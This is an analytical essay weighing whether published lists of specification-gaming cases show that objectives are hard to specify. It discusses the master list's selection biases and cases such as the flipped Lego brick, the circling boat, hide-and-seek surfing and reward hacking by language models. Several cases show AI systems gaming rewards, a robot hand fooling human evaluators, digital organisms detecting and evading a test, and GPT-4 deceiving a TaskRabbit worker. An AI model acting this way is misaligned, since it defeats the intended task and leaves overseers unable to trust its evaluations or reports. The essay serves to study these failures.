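# The skeptical reading of specification gaming lists as selected designer errors

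## What specification gaming is and what skeptics say about the lists

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, but animals can do it too. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each.

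Since 2018, AI safety researchers have cited public lists of specification gaming cases as evidence that objectives are hard to write down correctly. Skeptics answer that the lists are selected anecdotes about designers' mistakes, mostly in games and simulators, and that the designers could fix those mistakes once they saw them.

Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, a method of training a program (the agent) by trial and error. At each step t the agent observes the state of its surroundings, x_t, and chooses an action, u_t. A rule that the designer has supplied, the reward function r, turns the two into a number. Training then adjusts the agent's internal parameters, θ, to raise the expected total

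J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · r(x_t, u_t) ]

Here E is the average over the ways a trial may go, and γ is a discount factor that normally makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. The designer's purpose enters this formula only through r. If r gives a high number to a state the designer would call a failure, training pushes the agent toward that state as readily as toward success.

Designers can seldom compute what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy instead. Rudner and Toner distinguish the "ideal specification" (what the designer wants), the "design specification" (the proxy the designer builds in) and the "revealed specification" (what the system does in use). Their example is a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. Its proxy might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalize slowness or a wrong final position. Specification gaming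 occurs when the system does well on the design specification but badly on the ideal one.

An exploit is one way of gaming a specification. Researchers call it reward hacking when the exploit targets the reward or score that developers use to train or grade a system. This is the usual term when the system is a language model, the text-producing program behind a chatbot.

### The Lego-stacking arm

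In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The simplest reward is one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. With only that reward, the arm did not learn the full task, because random movements almost never produce a stack, so the agent had no successes to learn from. The team therefore rewarded intermediate steps as well, a technique called reward shaping. In the published version, reaching the brick earned 0.125, lifting it at least 3 centimeters above the table earned 0.25, and stacking it earned 1.

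The team used lifting as a proxy for grasping, reasoning that a brick can be 3 centimeters up only if the arm is holding it. This holds as long as the program measures height from a sensible point on the brick, which at some stage of the work it did not. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. An arm can raise that face by gripping and lifting the brick, but turning the brick upside down is much easier, and the agent collected the reward that way.

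Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller statement of the goal would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Anyone who has seen the flip can add these conditions.

Popov and colleagues mention the flip in part of one sentence and don't say how many runs produced it. In the same sentence, they report two other failures of their reward: some agents learned a grip unsuitable for stacking, and others would not stack at all because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward arrived. Even so, the trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The team also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards, by starting trials at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. A reward given only for completing the task was then enough,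 although this method requires such a controller or a human who can demonstrate the task.

### What the lists can support

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, has maintained the best-known list since April 2018. This master list is a public spreadsheet that combines earlier collections and is open to submissions. It began with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. Rudner and Toner referred policymakers to it in their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Krakovna has used it to argue that safety problems need general solutions. People who see a single example tend to reply that the designer can just close that loophole, but she has found that reply harder to sustain against fifty examples.

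Such a list might support any of three claims, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest is that exploits exist. One documented case is enough for this, and the Lego arm will do.

A stronger claim, that exploits are frequent, requires a base rate, meaning the share of all comparable systems, tasks or runs in which an exploit occurs, whether or not anyone reports it. Sixty examples don't establish that share without the total number of cases. Sixty exploits would be alarming if researchers had trained three hundred agents over the period, but might be a curiosity if they had trained three hundred thousand.

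Arguments about future AI depend most on the claim that exploits are a general tendency that grows with capability. Testing this claim requires giving weaker and stronger systems the same flawed objective and comparing the results. A growing list of exploits can't replace that comparison, since it may be growing simply because more people are training agents or because more people know where to submit amusing examples.

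In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described examples of specification gaming, called the behaviors "common", and expected the problem to become more challenging as AI systems become more capable. The list alone shows only that such behaviors exist.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contains a version of the tendency claim for language models. If the rewards are imperfect on some training tasks, training could reinforce hacking on those tasks, and the model could then carry the habit over to new tasks after release. How far the habit carries seems to depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Alibaba's Qwen 3 models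 tend not to generalize a propensity to hack from one coding problem to others. When they trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. This difference counts against treating the tendency as uniform, and a list of successful exploits would not show it.

### The objections and the replies

Skeptics of the lists tend to run several complaints together.

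One complaint is that the examples are selected anecdotes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar complaint about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The paper acknowledges that a large literature reports specification gaming, but its comparison with ape language research also fits the lists. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes recorded the most impressive signs and did not ask how often such signs would occur by chance. Their claims collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between the chimp Nim and his trainers and analyzed the full record. A defender of the lists can reply that selection ruins an estimate of how common exploits are but does not make the exploits less varied.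 Krakovna and colleagues do rely on variety, citing the "sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game an objective.

Another complaint is that the cases record errors that a competent designer could have avoided. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar argument about hypothetical machines, rather than the lists, in a 2019 exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that people build machines with misaligned objectives "all the time", and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks.

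LeCun also argued that mistakes are easy to fix. In the same debate he called for a mechanism to change objectives quickly when problems surface, and he noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the same fact supported his own side, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and found out only afterward. Rudner and Toner's view partly supports both men. They say crude failures, such as a simulated robot that exploits a bug, usually become obvious well before deployment. They worry about subtle failures that may appear only at large scale or after a long time. They cite a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned from past hiring to give lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's". Engineers on the project discovered this after several months.

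The remaining objection is that the evidence comes from toy environments, meaning games, simulators and artificial tests where failure has no consequences outside the experiment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refer to "a long list of amusing examples from game agents" and expect agents of that design to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar accepts that most clear examples come from toy environments but finds some in deployed systems, where they have harmed people.

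Each of these objections can be true while the others are false. Someone could handpick a list of mistakes that careful designers also make. An elementary error can do damage for years if nobody notices it until the system has a billion users. An exploit in a video game might survive several attempts to fix it. And a representative sample could consist of easily fixed exploits in simulators, so that the skeptics would be wrong about selection but most of their case would still hold.

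The Lego arm case supports much of the skeptics' reading. The wrong reference point was a designer error, it occurred in a simulator, and the team still trained an arm that stacks bricks. Without counts, it is harder to judge whether the case is also unrepresentative. But a team of specialists had three distinct reward failures in one project, which suggests that such errors were not flukes, at least for shaped rewards on a task with several stages.

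### DeepMind's argument from 2020

Like the skeptics, Krakovna and colleagues attribute these behaviors to misspecification of the task, not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that flips the brick has worked as it should, because it found an easy way to a high score. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare algorithms can take a high score as a good sign even if it came through a loophole, but the loophole matters to someone who wants the bricks stacked.

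They next argue that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. Suppose a reward function has a slight flaw that only an intricate sequence of actions can exploit. A poor algorithm never finds the sequence and settles on something close to the intended solution, but a very good one may find it and will then prefer it if it scores higher. They conclude that researchers' skill at specifying tasks must keep up with agents' skill at finding solutions.

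The post accepts the description "designer error" but disputes that better designers will make the problem go away. It gives several reasons why errors recur. Adding shaping rewards can change which behavior scores best, as in the well-known case of a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. A desired outcome also usually has several conditions, and designers can easily leave one out.

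Designers also rely on assumptions they never state, because the relevant details never occurred to them. This is the authors' answer to the point about toy environments. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulated physics, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but the authors give two hypothetical examples of how a system that optimizes road traffic could go wrong there. Its designer might assume, without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one. The agent may also be able to alter the objective itself, for instance by nudging users toward destinations that are easier to reach.

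Another difficulty is that the search that finds exploits also finds good ideas. In the post, Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick to move 37, the surprising and pivotal move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. They place the two on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. A designer who simply penalized unexpected behavior would risk losing good solutions too.

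The argument is incomplete as evidence for the tendency claim. It shows how a stronger algorithm could do worse by its designer's standards, but the post reports no experiment comparing agents of different strength on the same flawed reward. The argument also depends on whether agents or the people who write their objectives improve faster. LeCun was confident about the people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education shape human objectives only from outside. Krakovna and colleagues were less sure, partly because learning a reward from human feedback, the obvious alternative to writing one by hand, can also be gamed when the agent can mislead the person giving the feedback.

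## How the master list's examples were selected

Krakovna's list grew from 30 examples to around 60 in its first two years. The latest count is 62, from an undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, whose newest entry cites a paper from 2021. Longterm Wiki's reference page about the list, *specification gaming examples database*, mentions "hundreds of examples" but gives no count.

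The list drew on earlier collections, including those of the essayist Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. In the copy's credits column, fourteen entries trace to a single 2018 paper on digital evolution, ten are credited at least in part to Branwen, and five to Jan Leike, a co-author of DeepMind's 2020 post. Together, these three sources account for nearly half of the entries. Anyone could contribute through a public form, but only four entries are credited to anonymous submissions made that way.

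The list's growth is a poor guide to how often new exploits occur. Two of the anonymous submissions describe work from 1994 and 2008, so some additions were old cases that nobody had sent in before. A comment under the Alignment Forum version of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's post announcing the list, attributes a number of new submissions to "recent attention". Of the 62 entries, 32 cite a source from 2017 to 2019, and only one cites anything later. Part of this concentration is due to researchers training many more agents in those three years than before. But exploits surely did not stop in 2020, so it is more likely that people stopped submitting them.

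Krakovna also decides what counts as specification gaming. In the 2018 post, she calls it a "somewhat vague category" and restricts it to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She checks submissions against this rule and leaves out behavior that is merely surprising. This makes the entries easy to recognize but less representative. A system that does its job slightly worse because its proxy is slightly off would not qualify, although Rudner and Toner worry more about subtle failures than crude ones.

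Even so, some entries are borderline. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, won a naval war game two years in a row with fleets that exploited the rules, and winning is presumably what its designer wanted. Another entry describes an agent that makes a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intended feature. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes an entry about a skin-cancer model that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy. The later copy has no such entry, so entries seem to have been removed as well as added.

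### What kinds of system are on it

A few of the 62 entries are hard to categorize, such as a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator.

| Kind of system | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 27 | An agent pauses Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing |
| Simulator | 26 | Creatures bred for speed grow very tall and fall over |
| Physical device | 4 | A robot vacuum cleaner drives backward because it has no bumpers at the rear |
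| Other software | 4 | A program-repair tool deletes the file that holds the correct answers |
| Language model | 1 | A text generator turns obscene after a bug flips the sign of its reward |

Games and simulators make up 85% of the list, so the skeptics are right that its evidence comes from toy environments. The only entry from a released commercial product is also from a game, Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled opponents acquired extremely powerful weapons. The cause appears to have been a networking fault, so the entry is a doubtful example of specification gaming.

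The four physical devices are a hobbyist's vacuum cleaner, a Lego robot and two electronic circuits. They are few, but one of the circuits is good evidence that exploits don't need a simulator bug. An algorithm was supposed to configure the circuit as an oscillator, a device that generates a regular signal. Instead, it built a radio that picked up signals from neighboring computers. The designers had assumed that the signal had to come from the circuit, which is the kind of unstated assumption Krakovna and colleagues warned about in 2020.

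The proportions also depend on what is easy to see. A creature that somersaults when it should walk looks wrong to anyone who watches the video, and games and simulators produce such videos easily. An office program that earns a good score in a slightly wrong way leaves less obvious evidence. The copy includes only one language model mostly because it is old. People still cite the list in discussions of newer systems, however. In July 2026, an article on language models in an obedience experiment linked to the 2018 post.

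### How the largest source gathered its stories

Fourteen of the entries come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). In digital evolution, a program generates many candidate designs, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, makes altered copies of the best scorers, and repeats this for many generations. The fitness function has the same role as the reward function in reinforcement learning, and candidates can exploit it in the same way.

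The paper's organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of each chosen story co-authors. The stories are first-hand, which is an advantage over rumor. But the sample was selected twice, first by researchers who sent in their best stories and then by the organizers, who picked the best of those. Some of the 32 are cases where evolution did better than expected or resembled biology, rather than exploits.

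Compiling the master list added a second round of selection. Its fourteen entries come from about ten of the anecdotes, and several exploits in the paper have no entry in the copy. These include a lens design that met its formal requirements with a lens more than 20 meters thick, and a set of programs that stayed within a limit on processor use by sleeping forever.

Lehman and colleagues also explain why most such cases are never published and instead circulate by word of mouth. Researchers usually see an exploit as an obstacle to the question they are studying, so they fix the bug and move on. Surprise is subjective, which makes it hard to fit into a scientific paper. By convention, authors report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one they ran, and reviewers often penalize those who don't.

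One example on the master list dates from a 1997 class at the University of Texas. Students entered programs in a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board, and one evolved player won many games by moving extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their models of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The copy of the master list cites the 2018 paper, published 21 years after the event, as the original source.

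The stories are mixed evidence on whether exploits are easy to fix. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated the two, so evolution produced networks that ignored the objects and reversed their last result. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

Other fixes failed at first. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by the highest point its center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This time evolution produced a pole-shaped creature with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

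Charles Ofria had a harder time with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying when they encountered them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism about to copy faster than its ancestors.

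These cases count against the claim that designers can always fix exploits once they notice them. They do not establish how often a first fix fails, because two failed fixes make a better story, which people are more likely to submit.

Lehman and colleagues also point to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome, as a reason to be careful about blaming designers. Each entry on a list includes an explanation, which makes the mistake look obvious. Readers who judge from the entries alone that a competent designer would have avoided it already know what went wrong. The skeptics may still be right about a particular case, but their judgment is less reliable than it feels.

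"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" concludes from the diversity and abundance of its anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. Its method can't support that conclusion, because a request for surprising stories would bring them in whether one experiment in three produced them or one in three hundred. The authors' own testimony is better support, since they say experienced researchers in the field regard the phenomenon as common knowledge.

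### From a list to a rate

The steps between an exploit and an entry can be written as a product:

listed examples = projects × share with an exploit × share noticed × share reported × share listed

Each share applies to the cases that remain after the previous step. Only the left side is known. Suppose researchers carried out 10,000 projects (an invented figure) in which an exploit could have occurred, and the list has 60 entries, each from a different project. If people noticed, reported and listed every exploit, then 60 of the 10,000 projects had one, a rate of 0.6%.

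If researchers noticed half of the exploits, reported a tenth of those, and a fifth of the reports reached the list, then 1% of exploits became entries. The 60 entries would then represent 6,000 exploits, and the rate would be 60%. The same list would also fit a rate of 6% if one exploit in ten had become an entry.

The list gives a minimum rate of exploits but no useful maximum. At least 60 projects had an exploit, however many others went unreported, so the rate is at least 0.6% of the invented total. A skeptic who concludes from 60 cases in several decades that exploits are rare is assuming that nearly all of them were reported, and Lehman and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that. Concluding from the same list that exploits are everywhere requires assuming that very few were reported.

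Selection can distort the mix of examples on the list as well as their number. Krakovna attributes some of the list's success to its being fun to read, and she has seen many people share their favorite entries on Twitter. Amusing exploits are therefore more likely to be submitted than dull ones. A company that finds an embarrassing exploit in its own product also has little reason to submit it. Suppose one amusing exploit in ten reaches a list but only one dull exploit in a thousand. A list with 50 amusing entries and 10 dull ones would then represent 500 amusing exploits and 10,000 dull ones. The skeptics are right that the entertaining examples are unrepresentative, but it doesn't follow that the missing ones are fewer or less serious.

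The list is also a little less varied than the number of entries suggests. The 62 entries come from about 52 projects, and at least fifteen of them depend on bugs in a game or simulator. To measure a base rate, researchers have to fix the set of tasks before they look for exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a catalog of exploits by language-model agents, comes closer because it gives the total number of tasks. Its compilers told agents to look for ways to cheat and confirmed exploits in 331 of 1,860 tasks.

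### How far the critique of anecdotes carries over

Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming, not the master list, but their complaint about anecdotes also applies to the list in some respects.

One concern is that stories lose details as people repeat them. For example, OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-4 that the model tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and deceive him into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

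Two retellings also distorted the food-and-poison experiment, making a laboratory nuisance with a simple fix sound like a dangerous product. The experiment was part of a study of whether learning a new task destroys old knowledge. The master list's entry describes neural networks that classify edible and poisonous mushrooms and ignore the "input images". Hackaday called the case more worrying than the others and wrote that an AI trained to identify toxic mushrooms turned out to be unreliable "in the real world".

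Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many times the behavior in each example occurred and clearly describe the circumstances. The copy of the master list has eight columns, including title, description, video and original source, but none for the number of runs with the exploit, the number without it, or the fix. A few descriptions mention frequency, as when the hide-and-seek agents run off with a box "in rare cases".

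A single observation may be an accident. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player calling a good serve out. From one bad call, the opponent can't tell whether the player cheats or made a mistake. The comparison fits less well when an agent circles the same targets for an entire boat race, because the agent is repeating what training has reinforced and chance is a poor explanation. If an exploit turned up in only one run out of many, readers need to know how many runs there were.

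The critique applies least well to the interpretation of the evidence. Researchers who worked with signing apes disagreed about whether a string of signs was language at all, and a video could not settle the question. It is much easier to establish whether a brick is upside down. An entry on the list requires only a score, an outcome and a designer who wanted a different outcome, so it doesn't depend on any belief about what the agent knows or wants.

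Some of the wording does encourage such beliefs. One entry describes an algorithm that "deliberately dies" in a video game, and another a robot hand that "pretends" to grasp an object. In a comment preserved on Longterm Wiki, a reader of Krakovna's blog objected that even the words "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows the user's intent and decides to violate it. Summerfield and colleagues make the same objection to research on scheming. The list's descriptions, at least, can be reworded without losing the finding.

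The ape research includes a case that would fit the list. Herb Terrace asked whether the chimps had just found that signing rapidly brought food or tickles sooner, without learning any grammar. Summerfield and colleagues call this very similar to reward hacking. They treat the exploit as the ordinary explanation that the ape researchers should have ruled out, although in arguments over the master list the exploit is the claim that needs defending.

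The list lacks a record of ordinary cases like the one Terrace supplied. Lehman and colleagues suggested a modest step toward one in their own field, a survey of how often researchers encounter surprises. The answers would depend on memory and honesty, but they would also come from researchers with no striking case to report.

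## What it took to fix the boat, the robot hand and hide-and-seek

Three early entries on the master list, dating from 2016 to 2019, come from OpenAI. In each case the researchers published some account of what they did, or proposed to do, about the exploit, so these entries are a fair way to test the claim that designers can easily fix exploits once they notice them.

### The boat race

The boat comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on several games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

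The reward was the score built into CoastRunners, which OpenAI did not write. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

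The scoring presumably suited human players, who want to win a race whatever the points. OpenAI's mistake was to use the same score for an algorithm that had no other incentive to finish. The problem was obvious to anyone who watched the boat, but someone who read only the benchmark results would have thought the agent raced better than people.

Krakovna and colleagues count the points for targets as shaping rewards, like those for the Lego arm. Such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". To build a potential-based reward, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), such as the share of the course that the boat has completed. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

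F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the rewards along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A boat that earns 0.1 by moving forward loses 0.1 by moving back, and a full circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners break this rule, because the boat can return to exactly the same situation with more points than before.

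An obvious repair is a bonus for finishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that circling pays r = 10 points a second for the T seconds of an episode (one complete trial). Finishing pays a bonus B once, and a boat that completes the course also collects C = 400 points from targets on the way. Circling beats finishing whenever

rT > B + C

A 1,000-point bonus makes finishing worth 1,400 points. Circling earns 1,000 points in a 100-second episode but 3,000 in a 300-second one. The bonus is therefore large enough for the short episode, but it would have to exceed 2,600 points for finishing to score higher than circling in the long one.

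Even in the short episode, the boat might both circle and finish. If the course takes 60 seconds, it could circle for 40 seconds and then finish, for a total of 1,800 points. A larger bonus would not prevent this, because each spare second in the lagoon adds 10 points whatever the bonus is. Stopping the targets from reappearing would prevent it, as would a penalty of more than 10 points for every second before the boat finishes.

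A careful designer has plausible fixes to try, but OpenAI did not report trying any of them. Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to evaluate its behavior, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. They also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong. For example, an agent that had learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes were higher. Without a repaired agent, the boat is evidence of how an exploit arises, but not of whether it is easy to fix.

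### The hand in front of the camera

Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind reported results from one of these remedies, human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that had no access to a hand-written reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A program then fits a reward function to these choices. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

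P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for each clip, added up over its length. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The agent trains on the predicted reward while people continue to compare new clips.

The method could train behaviors that are difficult to specify by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

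The same post describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it fooled the evaluators by moving between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In this method, the reward depends on people's choices, which they base on what the camera shows, so the hand earns the same reward for appearing to grasp the object as for grasping it if the two look the same on camera.

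Watching the boat was enough to reveal its exploit, but the robot hand's exploit fooled the people who were watching and judging it. It worked only as long as they misread the picture, so they could not have been the ones to report it. OpenAI does not say who did. Someone may have looked at the scene from another angle or checked the hand's position in the simulator's data. Contractors in the paper's main experiments also had little time for doubt. They received a task description of one or two sentences, compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair.

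OpenAI's fix was to add thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth. The change was simple, as the skeptics would predict. OpenAI claims only that it "addressed this particular problem", and it gives no count of fooled judgments before or after. The reward still depended on the evaluators' impressions, so another behavior that looked like a grasp from that camera could still have earned their approval.

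As a more general safeguard, Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons throughout training, which they found prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the learned reward overrates a strange posture, the agent adopts it, people see it in new clips and reject it, and its predicted reward falls. This depends on people recognizing the exploit when they see it. More clips of the robot hand from the same camera would have brought more approval, because people couldn't see the exploit from that angle.

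The researchers also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the errors about the hand were systematic, because people who see the same misleading picture are likely to make the same mistake.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if the seekers can see none of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 40% of it, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can also lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

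The researchers hoped that this simple rule would lead to complex behavior, and it did. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. The hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there after only 10 million more. The researchers believed this would be the last stage.

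By 380 million games, the seekers had found another way into the fort. They brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed onto the box and rode it over, which Baker and colleagues call "surfing". The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move the box too. The mistake was in the simulated physics rather than in the reward for seeing the hiders, which was what the designers wanted.

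Baker and colleagues list other exploits, including hiders that ran away from the environment behind a shield of boxes and agents that took advantage of inaccuracies in the physics. They do not report how often any of these exploits occurred or explain how they spotted them. They tracked how far the agents moved boxes and how many boxes the agents locked, but surfing only slightly increased box movement. They also expected that evaluating agents by watching them would become intractable as environments grew.

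In the main version of the game, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-meter square, a large penalty when each step is worth 1 point. In a simpler version with a single fixed room, they lose points for leaving the play area or taking an object outside it. The penalty for taking objects seems to be a response to the hiders who ran off with boxes, but the paper does not explain why it was added or report what effect it had.

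The researchers left surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building a fort. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defense, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. A rule that agents can push only while touching the ground would presumably have ended surfing, but Baker and colleagues don't report testing one.

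The hide-and-seek paper's appendix comes closest to a measured series of changes. In a variant of the game, the seekers try to collect food and the hiders try to stop them. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with long boxes. This surprised the researchers, though it may not count as a hack under Krakovna's rule, since it does protect the food. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders who went too close to the walls.

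| Penalty for going near the walls | Training samples before the trick appeared | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stays in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders get out before closing the trap |
| During the whole game | 140 billion | Hiders stay near the center and push the seekers with a long box |

The penalty was meant to keep the hiders near the food, not to stop them from trapping the seekers, but it could have looked like a fix. If the researchers had stopped training the third version after 100 billion samples, they would have seen no trapped seekers and might have concluded that the penalty prevented the trick. Surfing likewise appeared only after the team thought the agents had run out of new strategies. A report that a fix held therefore needs to include how much training the agents had afterward.

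### Fifty systems or one system

Fifty examples are not enough by themselves to establish that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale, which is what Krakovna's list is meant to show. Suppose that in some system K different behaviors score higher than the intended one. Training finds one of them, the designer rules it out, and training finds the next. If no fix creates a new loophole, the designer needs K fixes. Fifty exploits in fifty systems show only that K is at least 1 in each. If K is exactly 1, each system needs a single fix, and closing loopholes scales about as well as ordinary debugging.

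Repeated fixes within one system are better evidence, but there are fewer examples. The clearest case so far is Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which got around two of his fixes before the third worked. Hide-and-seek had several exploits in a single environment, but the paper does not report a series of fixes for them. The boat and the robot hand each have one known exploit.

The argument is stronger as a point about foresight. A designer who can tolerate a failed first attempt only needs to notice and remove each exploit, even if this takes several rounds. If the first failure would do serious harm, the designer has to rule out the loopholes in advance, so it matters a great deal that experts in fifty projects did not foresee theirs. How worrying the list is depends on whether harmless warnings will precede serious failures, and on what developers do with those warnings.

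### Shah's case that developers will correct failures

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects the warnings to come and developers to act on them. AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). He gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, who prioritize the long-term future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this figure unusually high.

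His main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually. Systems would then fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and developers would learn from the smaller failures, "not just hack around" them and release the system again. He was much less optimistic about a sudden jump, and thought disaster was likely if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week.

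Shah knew others would dispute the part about learning from failures, and expected them to cite neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps whatever works. His counterexample was fairness. People noticed AI systems were treating some groups unfairly, and a lot of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

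In an online discussion of his views, a commenter argued that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work. The commenter gave the example of image generators, which researchers used to judge by how much probability they assigned to real images. A newer kind produced much more convincing pictures but left out whole classes of images, and the field adopted other measures. The commenter said that later attempts to restore the missing images were mostly hacks, and that the newer generators still did badly on the old measure.

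Shah answered that people might just have wanted good pictures, in which case the missing variety did not matter much to them. He agreed that researchers often settle for quick fixes, but said they do so only when the results have no immediate importance. He would have been more impressed by a case in which such a fix had caused real-world harm. He expected people to take a problem seriously if it was bad enough and the evidence for it was good enough.

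If Shah is right about this, the three OpenAI cases are a weak test of his optimism. The white lines are the kind of patch the commenter had in mind, but nobody was relying on the hand to grasp anything. OpenAI had even less reason to repair a boat in a video game. Researchers who leave such exploits alone may still be careful with a product, or they may treat it the same way. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind. To be useful, those studies would have to involve systems that people depend on.

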